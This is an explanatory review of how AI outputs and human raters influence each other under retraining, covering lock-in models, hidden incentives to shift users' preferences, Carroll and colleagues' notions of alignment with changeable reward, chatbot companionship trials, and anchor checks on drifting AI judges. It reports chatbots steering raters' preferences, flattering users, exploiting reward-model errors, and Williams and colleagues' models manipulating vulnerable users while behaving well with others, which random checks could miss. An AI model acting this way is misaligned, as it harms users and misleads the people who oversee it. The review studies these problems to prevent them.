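Without a penalty, the worse item ranks first, because its score has a stronger effect on later judgements of it. As the penalty L grows, the denominators 1 + L − b become more alike, and the stable signal determines the order. In this example, the penalty must exceed 1.2 to restore the correct order. A company that does not know b cannot tell from the scores whether its penalty is large enough. A very large penalty is also risky, because it shrinks all the scores towards zero. At L = 2, the two scores differ by only 0.024, which the company might not be able to detect with a limited number of noisy labels.

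Small differences in influence matter most when the influence is strong. On Hardt's click platform, an item with half its rival's quality would end up with the same score if its b were 0.95 and the rival's were 0.9. His conclusion that retraining preserves the ranking by stable signal therefore depends heavily on influence being equal across items, as his analysis of unequal influence shows.

He also offers a way to estimate b from the retraining scores. With no penalty and a starting score of 0, the worse item in the table gets scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.28. The score rises by 0.8 in the first round and 0.48 in the second, and dividing the second rise by the first gives b = 0.6. Subtracting b times the old score from the new one then gives s = 0.8, so a company could rank items by their stable signals after two rounds. With a penalty, multiplying the ratio by 1 + L gives b.

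This works only if s and b stay constant. If raters became stricter between the two rounds, as Arena's voters did over time, and s fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the third score would be 1.18 and the estimate of b would be 0.475. Hardt notes that successive scores can't separate the two kinds of change without further assumptions.

### Preferences that follow the model

In Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, raters have no stable signal to return to. Their preferences move towards whatever the model produces. Each round has three steps:

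1. Selection: the model produces several samples, and a rater picks one. Each sample has features, such as its topic or style, and the rater's preferences give every feature a weight. A sample's reward, r, is the weighted sum of its features. The chance of picking it is proportional to exp(t·r), where the sharpness t sets how reliably the rater picks the sample with the highest reward.
2. Retraining: the next model learns to reproduce the mix of samples that raters picked. The company may add reference data, which come from outside the loop.
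3. Drift: the raters' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. The drift rate sets how far.

In this example, a model writes 60% bulleted summaries and 40% plain ones, and each kind has its own feature. Raters start indifferent, with preferences of (0.5, 0.5), and choose between two summaries at a time. The sharpness is 1 and the drift rate is 0.5.

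In 36% of comparisons both summaries have bullets, in 16% neither does, and in 48% exactly one does. Indifferent raters pick the bulleted summary in half of the mixed pairs, so 36 + 24 = 60% of the chosen summaries have bullets. If preferences are fixed, the model keeps using bullets in 60% of its summaries forever.

With drift, the raters' preferences move halfway from (.5, .5) to the model's (.6, .4) and become (.55, .45). The reward for bullets is now 0.1 higher, so raters pick them in 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or 52.5%, of the mixed pairs. The next retraining gives 36 + 25.2, or about 61% bulleted and 39% plain. The raters then drift further towards bullets, and the change speeds up:

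| Retraining | Bulleted summaries | Raters' preferences after it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | (.50, .50) |
| 1 | 60% | (.55, .45) |
| 2 | 61% | (.58, .42) |
| 5 | 69% | (.66, .34) |
| 10 | 88% | (.84, .16) |
| 12 | 94% | (.91, .09) |

Bulleted summaries take over only because they were more common at the start. If the model had begun with 40% bulleted summaries, the raters would have learned to prefer plain ones.

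Wei and colleagues prove a "winner lock-in" theorem. If nearly all of the model's output is already of one kind, and raters' preferences are already close to that kind's features, the share of every other kind shrinks towards zero and the preferences converge on the features of the dominant kind. Any kind of output can lock in this way if its features differ from those of all the others. In the example, the theorem applies only once bulleted summaries make up about 95% of the output. Starting from 60% leads to the same result, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, so one has to calculate the rounds to find out.

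The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that an item eventually dominates if raters prefer it even slightly. The paper's equations contradict this when preferences drift quickly. Suppose that only 10% of the summaries have bullets and that raters slightly prefer bullets, at (.55, .45). After one retraining, about 10% of the summaries still have bullets, but the raters have read so many plain summaries that their preferences have shifted to (.33, .67). Bullets then die out.

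The loop also doesn't select for anything that raters don't respond to. If two kinds of output have the same features, selection favours neither. A rater who has no time to check may be unable to tell a summary with an invented figure from one with the correct figure, and the loop then wouldn't push the model towards the correct one.

### How much outside data prevents lock-in

Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data gives the loop a single end point, which it reaches from any start. In the example with summaries, suppose that the company adds outside data with equal numbers of bulleted and plain summaries to every round:

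| Outside data in each round | Where the share of bulleted summaries settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| More than 20% | 50% |

The 20% threshold comes from how much selection amplifies a small lead. When the output is close to 50/50 and preferences have caught up with it, selection increases the more common kind's lead by a quarter. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the lead shrinks if the model's own output makes up less than 80% of the training data.

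The theorem's condition is far stricter, requiring more than 99.7% outside data at a sharpness of 1. At a sharpness of 5, the value used in the paper's experiments, only about one sample in ten billion can come from the loop. According to the paper, the constants in this condition describe the worst case, and less outside data can be enough in practice. The theorem therefore shows that some amount of outside data always works, but gives no useful estimate of how much.

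Hardt applies his theory to language models trained on a mix of real text and their own output, and finds a much weaker requirement. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the real text by the share of its own output in the mix, so any constant share of real text, even 1%, eventually brings that distance close to zero. The requirement is weaker because nobody selects among the outputs in his setup, so nothing amplifies one kind of output's lead over the others.

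The speed depends on whether a company keeps its old training data. If 10% of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance halves in about seven rounds. If the company instead keeps all its data and adds new data in the same proportion, halving the remaining distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. This is slower because old model output stays in the dataset and dilutes each new batch of real text.

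### Airplanes, cats and sports news

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions by retraining real generative models on outputs selected by simulated users. One model produced small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and frogs, in roughly equal numbers. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 pictures, and the researchers used a formula to select 5,000 for the next round's training.

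When the simulated users started with a preference for airplanes alone, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and cats likewise became dominant when the users started with a preference for cats. Replacing half of the training data with a balanced set of real pictures held airplanes at about 50%, and replacing 90% kept all ten kinds close to equal whichever preference the users started with. A second type of image model reached about 59% airplanes in ten rounds, with almost the same result in three separate runs.

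The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write news on four topics. When the users preferred sports, sports made up over 90% of its output by the tenth round. The results with reference data were less clear here, because GPT-2 did not produce equal shares of the topics even when trained only on balanced real news.

These experiments provide little evidence about drifting preferences. Their simulated users wanted a single kind of output from the first round, and the main experiments used a drift rate of 0.01, so in 20 rounds the users' preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output. The paper's appendix reports that preferences changed in much the same way whether or not reference data kept the output varied, and attributes the shift in output to the mix of training data. At a drift rate of 0.3, airplanes came to dominate the output more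 slowly, because the users first drifted towards the model's varied early output. Selection by people with a fixed, one-sided taste would also have narrowed the output. The experiments did not show drift itself turning indifferent users into partisans, as in the example with summaries, and that effect has only been calculated.

The paper also gives a method for choosing reference data at low cost. Suppose a company wants frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, but pictures of them are expensive to collect. If reference data make up 33% of the training set, and each of the four kinds makes up 24.3% of the reference data, then each kind makes up 8% of the training set even if users pick none of the model's own pictures of it. In the experiment, this mix kept all four kinds above 8% at a cost of about 44,000 units. A balanced reference set cost 41,000 when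 it made up half of the training data, but left all four below 8%. At 80% of the training data, it met the target but cost 65,600. In the news experiment, the designed mix kept world news at 14%, just short of the 15% target.

The reference data therefore determine much of what the loop produces in the long run. In the summary example, the 50/50 split comes from the company's choice of outside data, and a reference set with 70% plain summaries would have led to mostly plain output.

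### Which assumptions fit real raters

Hardt's conclusion depends on the model leaving some part of people's judgement unaffected. This is most plausible when raters can check an answer, for example by running a program. On Arena, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner held steady during 2024 while voters became stricter, which suggests that comparisons contain a fairly stable part. A stable signal is harder to identify for matters of taste, such as whether a summary should have bullets, or for political opinions that a rater formed with a chatbot's help. The lock-in model seems to describe those cases better. The drop in topic variety in WildChat after model updates is consistent with that model, but also with other explanations.

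The strength of the influence is also uncertain. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, initially unbiased participants adopted about three quarters of the classifier's bias, which corresponds to a b of 0.75 in Hardt's formula. This is below the limit of 1, so the bias would fade over repeated retraining. But their classifier had first enlarged a bias of 3 percentage points in its training labels to 15. Hardt's formula doesn't include this amplification, because his models reproduce the average judgement exactly. If every retraining enlarged a small bias fivefold and people then adopted three quarters of the result, the bias would grow at first.

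Retraining may not learn what raters want even if their preferences never change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this case in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model is then retrained on those answers. In their analysis, this can reinforce the reward model's errors, especially when it is too simple to represent what people want. Hardt avoids the problem by assuming that a model can give every item its own score and that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data.

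Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a term to RLHF that accounts for how the chatbot's answers will change the reward model. They report that this term improved answers in tests on a version of Llama with about a billion parameters.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports more encouraging results for ordinary retraining. It used a large reward model in place of human raters, so the standard for judging answers stayed fixed. Over four rounds, the trained reward models came closer to this standard, although the gains were small after the third round and the chatbot still exploited some errors. The best results came from keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and restarting the chatbot from the same base model each time. Keeping old labels may have prevented the collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe, since the reward model continued to learn from answers that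 the chatbot no longer gave. But this method relies on old labels staying correct, and they may not if real raters' preferences drift.

The two theories also differ in whether earlier models still affect people. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic theory of performative prediction, people react to every model as if it were the first one released. Similarly, in Hardt's basic formula, only the current model's score affects the judgement, so a model's influence ends when it is withdrawn. In Wei and colleagues' equations, preferences carry over from round to round, and only new model output changes them.

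Real raters probably fall between the two mathematical models. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants made extra errors when they had the AI's advice, and more than half of those extra errors remained after the researchers switched it off. Hardt's formula implies that none would have remained, and the lock-in model implies that all would have. But the second measurement came minutes later, while retraining rounds are weeks or months apart. A company could learn which mathematical model describes its own raters better by having some of them stop reading the AI's output for several weeks and then judge a saved set of answers. If their votes returned to what they had been before they worked with the AI, retraining would have a stable signal to find.

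## Whose judgement counts when a system changes preferences

In Wei and colleagues' lock-in model, raters drift towards whatever the AI happens to produce. If a system is rewarded for ratings given after its output has changed the rater, training will also favour outputs that make people more generous raters. Whether the higher ratings count as success depends on whether we judge by the person's original preferences or the changed ones.

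### An incentive that training usually hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start with the example of a website that scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The score improves if the predictions get better, but also if the recommendations make readers' tastes more predictable or drive unpredictable readers away. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake.

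A system may have an incentive to shift people's preferences without learning to do so. If training scores each prediction separately, it doesn't reward a prediction for making later ones easier. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built two small tests to see which training methods reveal it.

In one test, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the other number has a variance of 1, that guess also reduces the next round's expected squared error by 1. A program fails the test if it learns to make this guess.

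The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, with the program playing against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has started giving up current reward to improve its own future circumstances.

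Programs trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training. This method runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had been cooperating were better off at selection time, so they survived.

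Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, also revealed the incentive without any selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that mostly repeats its last move usually receives a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so it estimates a higher value for cooperating.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the copies through separate environments so that when one copy makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. This brought results on both tests close to normal, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with few copies and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news site, where reading about a topic made readers more interested in it. There, population-based training produced a more accurate recommender but also changed readers' interests more.

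A chatbot company does something similar to population-based training if it gives several versions to separate groups of users for weeks and then builds on the version with the best ratings. A version could get the best ratings because its users had grown to like its habits, even if nobody had trained it to change their preferences. Moving users between versions would be equivalent to context swapping, but the news experiment gives little reason to rely on that method.

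### A decision problem in which the judge can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when its actions change the person it serves. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. In the standard version, a system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), and the reward function R never changes.

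The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her ratings. The reward becomes Rθ(s, a, s′), so two versions of the same person can rate the same event differently. The other change is to the transition function:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to both the new state s′ and the person's new cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person who will judge it.

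Suppose a chatbot gives a user two answers. If it leaves her preferences alone, she rates both answers 6. If it steers her, she rates the first answer 4, changes because of it, and rates the second 10. Her original self would have given that second answer only 3. Suppose also that the changed user, looking back, would give the first steering answer 8 and each of the ordinary answers 5:

| Chatbot's policy | Total from the original user | Total from the changed user |
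|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Steer her | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

The user prefers to be left alone at first, but once changed, she prefers to have been steered. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best for every possible version of the person. A company that adds up the ratings as they arrive gets 14 for steering her and 12 for leaving her alone.

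We cannot tell from ratings alone whether it is wrong for a system to steer a user's preferences. If a chatbot is drawing a user into a conspiracy theory, most people would call it manipulation. But the same ratings could come from a pupil who dislikes her first algebra lesson and later loves the subject. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story about the same mathematical problem can make the influence seem desirable.

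### How far ahead the system plans

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its rewards. With a horizon of one step, the chatbot leaves the user alone because that earns 6 points and steering her earns 4. With two steps, it steers her because that earns 14 points instead of 12. If she keeps giving 10 where her original self would have given 6, each further step adds 4 points to the advantage of steering.

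Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one. They prove that if her long-run average rating after the change is higher than any policy could get from her unchanged self, a system that maximises the ratings as they arrive will change her, provided its horizon is long enough. Even if the change initially loses the system 100 points and raises each later rating by only 0.1, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

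A short horizon rules out kinds of influence that take many steps, but it also rules out slow teaching, and it can hide the later harm from influence that works immediately. Suppose a user rates clickbait 8 and an alternative 6, but the clickbait makes her distrustful, so she rates the next recommendation 3 instead of 6. A system that maximizes only the first rating chooses clickbait, while one that maximizes the sum of both ratings chooses the alternative, which totals 12 points instead of 11. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

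A short horizon also offers only limited protection in RLHF. A rater votes after reading the answer, so the answer can flatter or persuade her before she judges it. This creates an incentive to influence her even if training optimizes only for that one vote.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. They differ mainly in whose preferences count:

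| Whose preferences count | Notion | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Real-time reward | Steer, 14 to 12 |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Myopic reward | Leave alone, 6 to 4 |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone |
| The person's at the start | Initial reward | Leave alone, 12 to 7 |
| The person's at the end | Final reward | Steer, 18 to 12 |
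| Those she would have had without the system | Natural shifts reward | Leave alone, 12 to 7 |
| Those the designer considers correct | Privileged reward | Depends on the designer |
| Those of every version she could become | ParetoUD | Leave alone |

Five of the eight leave the user alone in this example, but each of them goes wrong elsewhere.

Real-time reward and final reward both give a system an incentive to make people easier to please. Final reward is more permissive because it ignores any objection a person had before her preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues say that real-time reward resembles recommenders that maximise clicks, and that final reward resembles RLHF with votes that raters cast after reading an answer.

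Initial reward protects whatever the person wanted at the start, even if it was a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he starts to have doubts, it draws him back in. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because he will keep requesting the same material.

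Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would now rate every step at −10. The same problem arises under natural shifts reward, because he would have kept his ambition without the system, and under privileged reward if the designer favours that ambition.

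Forbidding influence altogether avoids this, but it also rules out education and therapy. In most of the paper's examples, constrained real-time reward only allows the system to do nothing.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own attempt to allow beneficial influence. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version without becoming worse for another. In the example with two answers, steering does not qualify because the original user would lose 5 points.

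However, this gives a veto even to versions of the person that only manipulation could produce. Suppose a chatbot could explain to a user why a conspiracy theory is false. The version of her who might have come to believe the theory would object to the explanation, so the chatbot could not give it. Doing nothing is always acceptable under this standard, and is often the only acceptable policy.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are very small and show only that each notion can fail, not how often it would. A ninth notion might do better. But they assumed that the system knows exactly what people want and how that will change, so better measurement of preferences would not solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose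 preferences should count.

The language models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user approval also learned to target vulnerable users for manipulation, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. But the result does not show that training would change what users want, as in the example, because a model can exploit an existing weakness without changing a person's preferences.

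### Telling good changes from bad ones

In a DR-MDP, a person can rate events but cannot directly rate a change in her own preferences. An earlier paper, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), argues that such ratings matter. It calls people's views on how their preferences should form "preference-change preferences". Someone may be happy for an argument to change her mind but object to a hidden nudge with the same effect. The paper cites the view that unconscious influence violates autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she wants what she wants.

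This test separates the algebra teacher from a covert manipulator, even if their pupils give identical ratings. But a system that can change what people want might also change which kinds of influence they accept, so it matters whether they are asked before or after the system has influenced them.

Another common answer is to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as only a partial solution. It works when people change because they have learned something, but their values can also drift, or they can choose to become different, and then neither the earlier nor the later self is better informed.

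Sharma and colleagues propose that an interaction disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic, or her actions less faithful to her values. For example, if a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above nature when she doesn't really rank them that way. Deference or a change in behaviour doesn't count on its own, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS.

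The difficulty is in observing authenticity, because users' values often don't appear in a chat transcript.

The most direct reply to Carroll and colleagues comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider ParetoUD too conservative, because influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

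- It should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline, which in education might be the influence of a human tutor.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

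In the example with two answers, the changed user would endorse having been steered, so the second constraint has the same weakness as final reward. The third might prevent the steering, but only if someone sets a low enough limit. Kanwal and Tran do not settle where to set the limits, what baseline to use or how to measure preferences, and acknowledge that these choices involve moral judgements. Their framework makes it easier to see what a company has decided, but the company still has to decide whose judgement counts.

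### A month of daily conversation

A trial with real users shows how hard this is in practice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss set personal topics, set non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice.

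On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, and the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. They could tick several options, so someone who added AI to her list might still have wanted to talk to people. The shift depended on what people had been talking about:

| Assigned topic | Chose a human, before and after | Chose AI, before and after |
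|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% and 72.3% | 31.6% and 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% and 75.1% | 24.9% and 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% and 81.6% | 20.2% and 19.0% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what a month without it would have done. Because topics were assigned at random, personal conversations probably caused much of the difference between the first and last rows. However, the personal group was already 11 points more open to AI at the start, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The analysis adjusted for first-day answers, but only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, and those who dropped out or were excluded may have differed between groups.

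The same paper reports two experiments that suggest why preferences shifted. Participants spent five minutes telling either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so part of the change looks like learning, though they learned only how AI compares with a stranger, not with a friend.

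### Wellbeing and wanting more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the wellbeing results of the 28-day trial. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without AI, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

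Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so this may partly reflect lonely people talking more. The comparison between topics is better evidence because topics were assigned. At the same level of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The personal-topics group, whose preferences moved furthest towards AI, therefore showed no clear gain in wellbeing.

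A separate trial found that people can want more of a chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it friendlier and more personal for some participants and more distant for others. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

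Yet at the end of the month, participants with the friendlier versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better than other participants'. Across the trial, 23% of participants grew more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings that companies usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly, relationship-seeking model in the long run.

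### Which judgement should count

Judged by participants' answers on the last day of the 28-day trial, personal conversations with ChatGPT were a success, because more people wanted them by then. A company that trained a model on such answers would reward whatever had drawn people towards the chatbot, much as the flattering GPT-4o update did well in tests that counted returning users. The trial measured the change in preferences but did not train a model on it.

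Judging the change by participants' first-day answers would treat any move away from human partners as a loss, even for someone who had never had anyone to confide in. That reads too much into the answers, because a participant who wanted to talk to a person in week one might not mind wanting something else in week four, and the survey didn't ask. Judging by the preferences people would have had without the system would require a group that didn't use AI. The non-personal group is the nearest substitute, and its preferences hardly changed.

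A person's judgement after her preferences change deserves more weight if she learned something relevant, knew the experience might change her, and is no worse off in ways that don't depend on her new tastes. The five-minute experiments offer some support for the claim that people learn something relevant. It is more doubtful that people outside a trial know the experience might change them, because they rarely set out to get emotional support from AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that they usually drift into it from routine tasks, and that a good experience then makes them more likely to choose it again. The wellbeing results show no clear benefit from personal conversations, so the shift towards AI in the trial is not evidence that ChatGPT served these people well, though it doesn't show that they were wrong to change their minds either.

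Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional. A future trial could also ask participants three times whether they would welcome a shift towards confiding in AI: at the start, after a month of conversations, and after a further month without the chatbot. If participants approved all three times, it would be hard to call the change illegitimate. If they approved only while they were using the chatbot every day, a company would have good reason not to train on their approval.

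## Fixed reference labels and their limits

To check whether its raters have changed, a company can have them judge the answers in an anchor set again. The method also works for AI judges, and one careful recent test of it used an AI judge.

### A changed system or a changed judge

Some companies have a second AI model, the judge, score their chatbot's answers, and alert engineers when the average score falls. The chatbot may have gotten worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which has changed. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 answers that people have already rated. After every fifth live answer, the current judge scores one of the 200, chosen at random, and the monitor records the difference between the judge's score and the human one.

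Changing the chatbot doesn't affect these marks, because the 200 answers are already written, but changing the judge affects both these marks and the live ones.

The test compares the current gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the gap at the start, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people. If the judge used to mark the anchors 5 points above the human labels and now marks them 2 points above, it has become 3 points stricter. The human labels cancel out when one gap is subtracted from the other, so the test could detect a shift in the average even if the labels were wrong. The labels still make the comparison less noisy and show whether the new judge is closer to people's verdicts.

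Suppose a chatbot's average score falls from 80 to 74 while the anchors' average falls from 80 to 75. If the judge has become stricter by the same amount on old and new answers, that explains five points of the chatbot's six-point drop, and the remaining point reflects a decline in the chatbot. But if the change in a single anchor's score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the five-point estimate from 200 anchors has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the chatbot may not have got worse.

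Li's method doesn't attempt this subtraction. It only returns a verdict that nothing changed, that the chatbot changed or that the judge changed. A monitor that looks for a change after every answer has many chances to raise a false alarm, so Li treats the check as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it at each anchor:

new stake = old stake · (1 + w · (q − g))

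Here g is the gap between the judge's mark and the human one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is its average at the start, and w is the size of the bet. This bet wins if the judge has become stricter, and a second bet wins if the judge has become more lenient. If a stricter judge lowered g by 0.1 on every anchor and w were 1, the stake would grow by 10% each time and pass 100 at the 49th anchor. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and by a theorem from 1939 the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor runs ten bets, one in each direction for each of five rated qualities, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long it runs.

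Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after the first 300. The table shows how often the method blamed the judge:

| Change to the judge | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version, slightly more lenient | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter instructions are the harder test because the live monitor checked only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge could not have made the chatbot look worse. In half of the runs in the second row, the chatbot had also got worse. Li's rule still reports only the change in the judge for those runs, on the grounds that a changed judge's scores for the chatbot should not be trusted. A real decline would therefore go unreported until the company had dealt with the judge.

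Li's method needs many anchors. With 50 instead of 200, and one check per 20 answers instead of one per five, it detected the more lenient version in only 4 of 60 runs. But it raised a false alarm in 3% of the streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed, compared with 75% for the usual alternative, an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation.

### When the judges are people

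Exam boards already check human markers in a similar way. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, describes trend scoring as a common practice in which markers re-mark a set of answers from an earlier occasion. *Automated and Human Scoring* (2024), part of the technical report on the international school test TIMSS, requires scoring guides and their application to stay the same between rounds so that results remain comparable.

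The core of Li's argument also holds for people, because an old answer can't get worse. But a rater may remember her earlier answer to an item and repeat it, which hides any change in her judgment. A company therefore has to leave long gaps between repeated items and mix them in with new work. It should also spread them over the working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes image annotators whose accuracy rose and fell within a session of 200 pictures even though they passed the attention checks.

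People also contradict themselves without drifting in any direction. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid 80 repeats among the uses of "rather than" that each of their annotators labelled. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other did so for 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so these changes almost cancelled out, whereas drift would have produced a net movement in one direction.

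*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that standard drift statistics can be misleading, depending on how testers choose the anchors (the answers to be re-marked). For example, suppose raters have become ten points stricter on mediocre answers only. If these make up a third of the anchors and a tenth of the live answers, the anchors' average falls by 3.3 points and the live average by 1 point.

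The subtraction in the earlier example assumes that raters apply the same standard to old and new answers. Health researchers make a similar assumption when they ask people to rate descriptions of imaginary patients, called anchoring vignettes, and use the results to adjust those people's ratings of their own health. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested the assumption among older adults in eight African and Asian countries and found that it failed in comparisons between countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* used vignettes to follow patients over time and raised doubts about their reliability. Detailed descriptions helped patients understand a vignette in the same way, but may have made it harder for them to identify with the imaginary patient and judge that patient as they judged themselves. Old chatbot answers present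 a comparable problem if raters mark them down for dated words such as "delve".

The biggest difference is that a chatbot can change its human judges, whereas in Li's setup an update to the chatbot never alters the AI judge. If raters got used to a new version's bullet points and started to mark down anchors in plain prose, an engineer could correctly infer from the anchor scores that the raters had changed, but would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot was not responsible. Finding the cause would still take a comparison group.

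### Criteria written before the AI's suggestions

A company can also freeze its criteria instead of its verdicts. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype for this. An expert reads several systems' answers to a question, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights or notes the information that matters. A language model then rewrites each note as a question about one piece of information, called a nugget. In the paper's example, an expert reading about the global demand for avocados notes a rise in crime in Mexico, and the model turns this into a question about how the demand contributed to the crime. The expert can edit the wording, and decides whether an answer must include the information, should include it or should avoid it. After that, the AI only checks which answers contain which nuggets.

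Dietz developed this because both of the usual methods have drawbacks. People who review an AI's proposed labels tend to approve them, which inflated GPT-4's F1 in the vaccination study. Labeling without seeing the AI's scores avoids that influence, but giving one overall mark to a long answer is hard, and people get tired, miss details and revise their standards as they go.

Written criteria would help the hypothetical firm whose raters came to prefer bulleted summaries. The firm could require a summary to give the article's main caveat and use only figures that appear in the article, and it could give no credit for bullets. If the bulleted summaries still won in June, the raters' growing preference for bullets could not be the reason.

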